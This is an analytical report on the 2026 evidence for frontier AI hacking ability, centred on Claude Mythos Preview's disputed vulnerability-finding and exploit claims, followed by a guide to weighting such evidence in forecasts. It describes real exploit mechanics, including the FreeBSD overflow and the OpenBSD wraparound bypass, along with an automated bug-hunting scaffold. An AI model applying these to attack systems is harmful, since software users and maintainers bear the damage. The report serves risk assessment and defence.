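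Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can be checked without using time horizons. Lyptus estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, about one doubling. AISI compared success rates directly for two later open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found gaps of 4 to 5 months on its short tasks and up to 7 months on its ranges. In its 2025 tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Both methods indicate that attackers can expect a freely available model to match the best closed ones in well under a year, although AISI cautions that this may not hold for the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

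## Claude Mythos Preview: company claims and outside tests

Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models that broke AISI's trend in early 2026, is the subject of the most disputed claims about AI hacking. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Outside tests have since confirmed a large advance in writing exploits, but the evidence for a similar advance in finding vulnerabilities is much weaker.

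### What Anthropic claimed and showed

Anthropic claimed in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the technical details on Anthropic's behalf. Their main examples were:

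- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security: a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any machine that answers network connections.
- FFmpeg, a program that decodes video: a 16-year-old flaw that automated testing had missed. The researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.
- FreeBSD, another operating system: a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server.
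- The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers: nearly a dozen exploits that combine two to four flaws and turn an ordinary user into an administrator.

The FreeBSD flaw is a faulty length check. The server copies part of a visitor's message into a space with 96 bytes left, but it accepts up to 400 bytes, so as many as 304 can spill into neighbouring memory. Two common protections were missing in that part of the code. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 were usable, so the model split the attack across six messages.

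Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file and ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and a final copy threw out trivial findings.

### What Anthropic withheld

Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the flaws, because more than 99% were still unfixed and the details would have helped attackers. Security researchers normally withhold details until a fix is ready, but this meant that outsiders had to take most of the claims on trust.

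As a partial remedy, the researchers published 15 hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Nobody can work out a file from its hash or later produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that document in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer.

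Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Fifteen documents would also cover only a tiny part of the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic claimed.

### What a chosen example proves

A working FreeBSD exploit proves that Mythos Preview can write one, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much each success costs when failed attempts are included, or whether an older model could have done the same. Anthropic provided some of this information, and it makes the examples look less dramatic.

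The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who wanted a flaw that serious would have had to budget for the whole search. They also report that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely.

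A security research company had already got an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with a person guiding it. Mythos Preview needed no guidance, which is a real advance, but a smaller one than a reader might infer from the exploit alone.

Comparisons on a fixed task are more informative. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to exploit vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The post doesn't give exact numbers of attempts, but a difference in attempts can't explain the gap. Even if Opus 4.6 had only 200 attempts and Mythos Preview had 1,000, the success rates would be 1% and 18%. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these were not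 complete attacks on Firefox.

In another internal test, each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause:

| Worst result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash (the two lowest grades) | about 250–275 | 595 |
| More serious memory corruption | 1 | a handful |
| Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |

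Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many ordinary crashes and gained full control ten times, up from zero. Several crashes can come from the same flaw, so the number of crashes isn't a count of vulnerabilities. Still, Anthropic's data already pointed to a bigger improvement in exploitation than in discovery.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes giving the flaws from Anthropic's announcement to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

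All eight models detected the FreeBSD overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on two checks that should never both pass. OpenBSD compares positions in a stream of data by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and the result has the wrong sign if the numbers are about two billion apart. An attacker who sends such a number passes both checks, and the system then tries to write to an address that doesn't exist and crashes. Only one of the eight models identified the whole sequence, and another labeled the code secure.

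Fort gave each model the faulty function and some context, and in some tests a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior". This makes the task far easier, an objection that the forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also raises. A model that recognises a flaw in 50 lines of code might never find those lines among the millions in an operating system.

The test also had no safe code in it at first. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave the models the corrected FreeBSD function, which has no overflow. Six models had three tries each, and they recognised the code as safe in only 6 of the 18. To see why this matters, suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten are vulnerable:

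false alarms = 9,990 × 12/18 = 6,660

share of reports that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 6,660) ≈ 0.15%

Someone would have to check 667 reports to find each real flaw. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on most code, because a recently repaired function looks more suspicious. But even at a false alarm rate of 5%, only about one report in 50 would identify a real flaw.

Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would find unaided, but argues that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway. That is partly right, since Anthropic's scaffold also sends each copy of the model to a single file. But Mythos Preview chose the files itself, got no hints and could run the program. A fair test, which Fort didn't run, would give the small models the same scaffold and whole programs, then count the confirmed flaws per dollar.

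AISLE's record on real software is better evidence. Fort lists 15 CVEs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and five in curl. Fort also writes that the company got its best results with non-Anthropic models. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort asked readers not to confuse this work with the "toy experiments" on small models. The record shows that a good system built on other models could find subtle flaws in heavily tested code before Mythos Preview existed.

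It doesn't show which system finds more. AISLE later compared the two using public CVE credits, and acknowledged that this leaves out findings that are still secret. Anthropic had far more of those at the time. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. There is less disagreement about exploits. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, both AISLE and a second group that repeated Anthropic's examples did not rule out that Mythos Preview was ahead.

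### curl, before and after

The maintainers of curl provided a test on a complete, real program. Curl transfers data, runs on billions of devices and has about 176,000 lines of code. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the result on the blog daniel.haxx.se in May 2026. Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug.

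Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Epoch AI inferred that these tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

But curl still had many flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record, and that AISLE had found six of the curl flaws that received CVEs this year. Stenberg had planned to publish the Mythos finding with that release, so at least 17 of the 18 came from other searches. The May scan missed those flaws, except any that developers introduced afterwards.

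The scan may have been weak. Stenberg never got direct access to the model, so someone else ran the scan, and he didn't know how many tokens it used. The scan report describes a review based on reading the source code, whereas Anthropic's scaffold lets the model run the program and test its ideas. The result is good evidence that one scan with Mythos Preview was no better than the tools curl already used, but weaker evidence about the most the model could find.

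Later scans by Anthropic gave mixed results. *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts on daniel.haxx.se describe a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. In September, an Anthropic researcher used it to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated the flaw high severity, its first at that level since 2023. It was a memory-safety flaw, and the May scan had reported none.

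In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Curl's team, which had recently tightened its standards for what counts as a vulnerability, confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. It classed 36 as real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and rejected the other four. Anthropic hasn't said which model the service uses, so neither result is evidence for or against Mythos Preview specifically.

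### Reports from Mozilla and other partners

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

That twelvefold increase doesn't show a twelvefold improvement in the model, because Mozilla didn't run the two models on the same code with the same tools and budget. The blog post *Firefox zero day* reports that Mozilla considered its custom scaffold central to the result and explicitly credited only three CVEs to Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview had fewer easy flaws to find, because an earlier search with Opus 4.6 had removed some of them. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an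 elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the advance was in speed and volume rather than in the kinds of flaw found.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that its other partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Epoch AI cautions that the partners received free credits and are not neutral. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, was also praising several frontier models, including OpenAI's, rather than Mythos Preview alone.

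The update gives better data on open-source software, because outside firms checked some of the findings. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as high or critical severity:

| Stage | Number | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, mostly by six outside firms | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real vulnerability | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

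The model's 90.6% accuracy rate is far higher than what the small models achieved on repaired code. Its severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But in the larger sample, only 69% of the real vulnerabilities (1,094 of 1,587) stayed in the top two severity levels.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and projected that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be serious. That assumes the reviewed cases are typical. In April the company said it sent the most severe bugs to reviewers first, and if it was still doing so, the remaining 4,450 may be less likely to be confirmed as serious. If they were confirmed only half as often, the total would be about 2,500. Either total would support the claim of "thousands", but reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 by May.

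In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust data it would not release, which is a fair complaint. He also found it suspicious that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, but this is weak evidence against the findings because maintainers can take months to fix a real flaw. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day window, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

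Some coverage made the backlog look worse by mixing different counts. The Next Web compared 97 fixes with more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and the Cloud Security Alliance calculated that less than 1% of everything discovered had a fix. But the 97 covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, while the 10,000 includes flaws that partners found in their own products. Mozilla alone had already fixed 271 flaws. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, so the 97 fixes amount to 6% of the relevant total.

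### Better model or bigger search?

Epoch AI also counted CVEs at 21 notable organisations. High- and critical-severity CVEs were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Publication lags behind discovery, so Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep rising.

The timing fits Project Glasswing, but the programme changed two things at once. It gave organisations a new model, and it gave them a great deal of free computing:

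vulnerabilities found = amount of searching × vulnerabilities found per unit of searching

The CVE count would also have risen by 262% if organisations had searched 3.6 times as much with a model no better than the last one. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to pay for five million runs at the $20 or so that each OpenBSD run cost. Organisations also put more staff on the work, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The CVE count is good evidence that AI-assisted searching found many serious flaws in 2026, but we can't tell from it how many of them Opus 4.6 would have found with the same money.

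A later version of Anthropic's crash test comes closest to a test at fixed effort. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. This lead over a cheaper model is clear but modest, and it might disappear if each model had the same budget instead of the same number of runs. Fort put the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, so a defender could run several Opus scans for the price of one Mythos scan.

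Schneier wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Mythos Preview did better than other models in Anthropic's crash tests, and no outsider has published an equal-budget comparison that contradicts those results. Epoch AI's view is more defensible. It holds that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both advantages save human reviewers a lot of time.

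### Epoch AI's index of exploit writing

For exploits there are proper benchmarks, and Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index. Companies test their models on different benchmarks, so a simple average would reward a model that had taken only the easy ones. Epoch AI adapted the method behind its general capabilities index, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In its basic form:

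expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A score of 50% on a hard benchmark therefore indicates higher capability than 50% on an easy one.

Epoch AI first corrected for tasks that no model could solve. It set the achievable maximum at 95% for CyberGym, where about one description in 20 is too vague, and at 65% for ExploitGym. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview used the intended vulnerability to run its own code in 157 of 898 tasks, which is 17% of the total and 27% of the 584 that Epoch AI counts as achievable. Opus 4.6 solved 15, so Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many, and the correction doesn't change that ratio. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

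It then fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of that line each model was:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both models were ahead of schedule. Their intervals overlap between three and five months, so the four-month difference between the models is uncertain. Epoch AI is nevertheless confident that Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits.

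Four sets of tests account for much of the jump, and Anthropic had a hand in three of them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain who did what:

- ExploitBench: Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's academic creators, who verified the results.
- ExploitGym: Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on a benchmark led by university researchers.
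- SCONE-bench: Anthropic helped to create this test of smart contracts and ran the models itself.

Only AISI's cyber ranges were independent throughout.

The ExploitBench result is the strongest of the three. The benchmark uses 41 old vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, with standard protections switched on. The model is given the patch for each vulnerability and has to build an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities and repeats the checks with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass by copying a fixed address. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing on 21 of the 41 in at least one of six attempts. No other model did this in the same scaffold, though one did it twice with a private scaffold.

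The SCONE-bench score may be less comparable across models. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, citing Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Cheng and colleagues made that statement about an updated version of the benchmark with only 12 contracts. If the other models' scores come from the larger set, the index slightly overstates Mythos Preview's lead. Correcting this would probably not change Epoch AI's overall conclusion, because the other results are strong enough to support it.

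### Why outsiders disagreed

In the spring of 2026, observers disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview or far behind it. Much of the disagreement arose because two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint from the stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who rated the two as equals were right about the version they had results for.

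AISI tested both checkpoints on its cyber ranges and published the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that includes industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
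| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had identical scores on The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint did better, but with ten attempts each, two equally good models could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that it had improved. They are more convincing alongside the result on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

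The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than the number of complete solves. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. On Cooling Tower, the checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure provides little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

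Saturated tests also hid differences between models. Mythos Preview scored near the top of the scale on Cybench and CyberGym, so a rival a few points behind could look equal. AISI's hardest capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, still left some room for higher scores, since the first Mythos Preview checkpoint had a 73% success rate.

The limits on each attempt also varied. AISI allowed 50 million tokens on its harder challenges and 100 million on its ranges, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. ExploitGym allowed two hours, which favours fast models, and ExploitBench allowed 300 turns. A model that works slowly but keeps making progress could therefore do well on the ranges and badly on ExploitGym without either ranking being wrong. ExploitGym also let each company's models use that company's preferred scaffold, while ExploitBench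 gave every model the same one.

None of these tests shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and the model began with network access. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to their network.

### Newer models and wider access

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model at hacking. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI describes it as modestly better. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Help Net Security's launch report describes it as better at finding bugs, but the benchmark results above predate that release.

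On the public evidence, OpenAI's models have advanced further than Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which is harder than either of the ranges Mythos Preview completed. Whether Mythos Preview was slightly or far ahead of GPT-5.5 therefore matters less for judging today's risk than it did in April.

Access has also widened. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Project Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic opened a programme in which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. Those models included Mythos 5.1 at the time.

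### Which of the April claims have held

| Claim in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is far better than earlier models at writing exploits | Held, with support from academic benchmarks and AISI |
| It found thousands of serious vulnerabilities | Probably true. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May |
| It is also far ahead at finding vulnerabilities | Not established. It was better in Anthropic's tests, but by much less |
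| It can exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser | Partly supported. At launch, the browser exploits were known only by their hashes |
| People with no security training can use it to get working exploits | Plausible, but Anthropic offered only anecdotes |
| Other models would soon match it | Held within months |

RAND's retest makes the claim about untrained people more believable, because weaker Claude models solved its challenges when given simple prompts. But those challenges were much easier than exploiting a modern browser, and nobody has published a trial in which novices used Mythos Preview.

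Anthropic also predicted that defenders would benefit most in the long run, after a difficult transition. It is too early to judge this prediction. Curl's maintainers are fixing more flaws than ever, but they felt so overwhelmed by AI-assisted reports that they stopped accepting any for all of July.

Anthropic's exploit claims were accurate, but not all of its predictions are as well supported. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, stay there or escape the police. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had explained in detail how some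 of its exploits worked.

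## How forecasters should weight the evidence

Forecasters should weight a report on AI hacking by how much more probable the report is if its claim is true than if the claim is false. They can't simply discard the flawed studies and trust the sound ones. Much of the evidence on Mythos Preview, for example, came from the company that makes it, yet most of the exploit claims held up.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

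The answer to that question is a number called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

To use the ratio, the forecaster converts their probability from before the report (the prior) into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, a prior of 20% is odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

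In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new model can break into a defended company network without help. The developer then publishes a demonstration of the model doing so. If the model has this ability, the developer had a 90% chance of producing the demonstration. If it doesn't, the chance was still 60%, because the developer could pick an easy target, retry until something worked and leave out the failures. An independent test on held-out tasks, which the developer has never seen, is much harder to pass by luck or selection.

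| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company demonstration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Independent held-out test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Both, if independent | – | – | 12 | 75% |

The demonstration is weak evidence because the 0.6 is so high. If the developer published every attempt and let outsiders check them, the figure might fall to 0.2. The ratio would then be 4.5, and the demonstration alone would raise the forecaster's estimate to 53%.

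A worthless study has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave a forecast unchanged. Someone who went from 20% to 40% because of the MIT ransomware paper should have gone back to 20% when critics exposed the flaws in its method. Going down to 5% would have treated those flaws as evidence that criminals don't use AI.

The same arithmetic helps with results that are "not statistically significant", such as the 18-point gain for novices on the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues. The standard error was roughly 11 points, so a measured gain of 18 points is about three times as likely if the true gain is 10 points as if it is zero. A forecaster who started at even odds between those two possibilities should move to 75% in favour of a real gain, even though "not statistically significant" sounds like evidence against one. The 75% is probably a little too high, because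 18 points was the largest gain RAND reported, and the largest of several results tends to be partly due to luck.

### Repeated reports and shared benchmarks

Suppose a newspaper has a 70% chance of covering the company's demonstration, and its reporters don't check the claim. They are just as likely to write the story if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1. Ten such articles also have a combined ratio of 1, which is why the many retellings of Anthropic's espionage report added no evidence for its claims. An article has a higher ratio only if the reporter found something out, for example by interviewing a victim.

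The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* resembles the withdrawn MIT figure, but that doesn't make it wrong. A forecaster should find the report behind it and check whether the researchers classified individual attacks or whole groups before giving the number any weight.

Agreement between opponents can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. If both camps based that view on the same test results, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those results.

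Two studies that share a benchmark fall somewhere between a repetition and a fresh test. Take the held-out test from the table, which has a ratio of 8, and suppose a second team gets the same result on the same tasks. If the teams' errors were independent, the forecaster could multiply by 8 again and go from 67% to 94%. But suppose that when the claim is false, 80% of wrong passes come from a fault in the tasks themselves, such as an exposed flag. That fault would fool the second team too:

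P(second pass, if the claim is false and the first test passed) ≥ 0.8

highest possible ratio = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

The second study then raises the probability to at most 71%. The same problem affects the doubling times from Peters and Lyptus, which share five benchmarks.

### Correcting for direction and age

Contamination raises scores, so it makes a success less informative and a failure more so. A model that fails even though it has seen the answers probably lacks the skill. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Suppose a capable model passes a test 90% of the time with good tools but only 30% of the time with poor ones, while an incapable model passes 5% and 2% of the time. Starting from 50%, a failure has these effects:

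good tools: ratio = 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.11, so the probability falls to about 10%

poor tools: ratio = 0.70 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.71, so the probability falls to about 42%

The failure with poor tools is very weak evidence, and Meta's 2024 results were roughly as weak. A success with the same poor tools would have a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. When a study has faults that bias its results in both directions, as Meta's did, forecasters need to estimate the effect of each, because they may not cancel out.

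Evidence that a model failed at a task goes out of date faster than evidence that one succeeded. Newer models seldom lose an ability that older ones had, but they may succeed within months at tasks where older ones failed. The best correction is a newer model's result on the same tasks, as in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues. If no such result exists, a forecaster can extrapolate from the measured doubling times, but should try both the fast and the slow estimates.

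Extrapolating scores as odds rather than percentages also helps. The top score on Cybench rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 35% around the end of that year, a 4.8-fold increase in the odds, from 0.11 to 0.54. Adding another 25 points predicts 60% a year later, while repeating the growth in odds predicts 72%. The actual score was 82%. The comparison is rough because the scores came from different scaffolds and numbers of attempts, but adding percentage points generally underestimates progress when scores are low.

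### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Forecasting harm takes more than a correct estimate of capability. For example, a certain kind of disaster might have a 10% chance of happening next year if a model can carry out the attack and a 4% chance if it can't. A forecaster whose confidence in the capability rises from 67% to 95% should then raise the forecast of the disaster only from 8.0% to 9.7%. The forecast depends more on the 10% and 4% estimates, which no hacking test measures.

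The most detailed attempt to estimate such numbers is by the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of specific threats, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each calculates:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

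The procedure has four main steps:

1. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary stage, such as getting in or moving between machines.
2. Choose a benchmark for each factor, either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.
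3. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence in that range.
4. Draw a random value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiply them, and repeat many times. The results form a distribution of expected harm. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

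In seven of Murray and colleagues' nine risk models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected harm compared with no AI. Expected harm rose further when they assumed an AI that could solve every benchmark task. AI systems have since come close to solving every task in Cybench, so the October 2025 setting probably understates current AI capability on that benchmark.

Every step is uncertain. Attackers don't publish their failure rates, so even the estimates without AI rest on patchy data, much of it two or three years old. No data connect a Cybench score to the number of ransomware gangs, so that link rests entirely on judgement. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), yet the risk model with the largest increase from 2025 AI was the one for amateur phishing. The four factors are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two,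 and the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four.

The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard, both of which raise the estimates. But the estimates could also be too low, because a few catastrophic attacks could cause much of the total damage, and experts find such events hard to account for.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small businesses. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, before a group discussion and a second round. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing the roles of five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

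In the ransomware model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once multiplied together, the human estimates could imply an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude also gave narrower ranges. It sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes no sense because Claude had been told that the more capable AI could also do every easier task.

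People made mistakes too. One expert estimated a factor with AI help at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

Claude's estimates are therefore usable as a first guess at probabilities, but they are probably too low for quantities and much too confident. Five personas of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Oddly, AI reduced the estimated harm in two of the nine risk models, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to Claude replacing wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average.

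The modelers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where two forecasters disagree, such as over the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

### How past cyber forecasts turned out

Few forecasts about AI hacking have been precise enough to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) supplied the security numbers for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI development.

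| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median: top Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Dean: Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 80% | 82%, under different conditions |
| Dean: Cybench score at the end of 2026 | 100% | Near 100% for a model released in February 2026 |
| Survey median: chance that OpenAI raises its cyber risk rating from low to medium in 2025 | 60% | It did |

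The survey's respondents expected faster progress than most people, but their Cybench forecasts were still 20 points too low. Based on the reasons a few dozen of them gave, Epoch AI suggests that they didn't extrapolate the trend and that they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish alarming scores. So some of them allowed for a bias in the evidence that turned out to be small.

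Dean did extrapolate, using an S-shaped curve that amounts to steady growth in the odds, and had a few more months of data. The forecast was for a company's best unreleased model, with ten attempts at each challenge and a limit on cost, so the public 82% is only a rough check. Dean expected unreleased models to be ahead of public ones, which suggests 80% was, if anything, too low.

Both forecasts were about a score, though, and Cybench scores include copied and exposed flags. Milner and colleagues later audited the flags and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% of those from Cybench. Applying that rate to the 82% gives 51%, below the survey's forecast. This figure is rough because the audit used a strict count and covered newer models, but it shows that the 20-point miss doesn't measure how far ability itself exceeded expectations.

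Dean's success is also weak evidence for the more dramatic parts of the forecast. Dean defined a "hacking horizon" as how long a top team of five would need for tasks that an AI solves half the time. In the forecast, it rises from 50 minutes in December 2025 to 5 hours in December 2026, doubling every 4.6 months, which is close to the measured rates for similar quantities. It then reaches 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours that December, doubling about every two weeks by the end. That acceleration comes from an assumption that AI will speed up AI research enormously, which Cybench results from 2025 can't test.

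Forecasters can check their judgement against a simple trend. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of a large tournament on existential risk, reports that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and domain experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Both beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

### Has doubt led people to expect too little?

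Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September.

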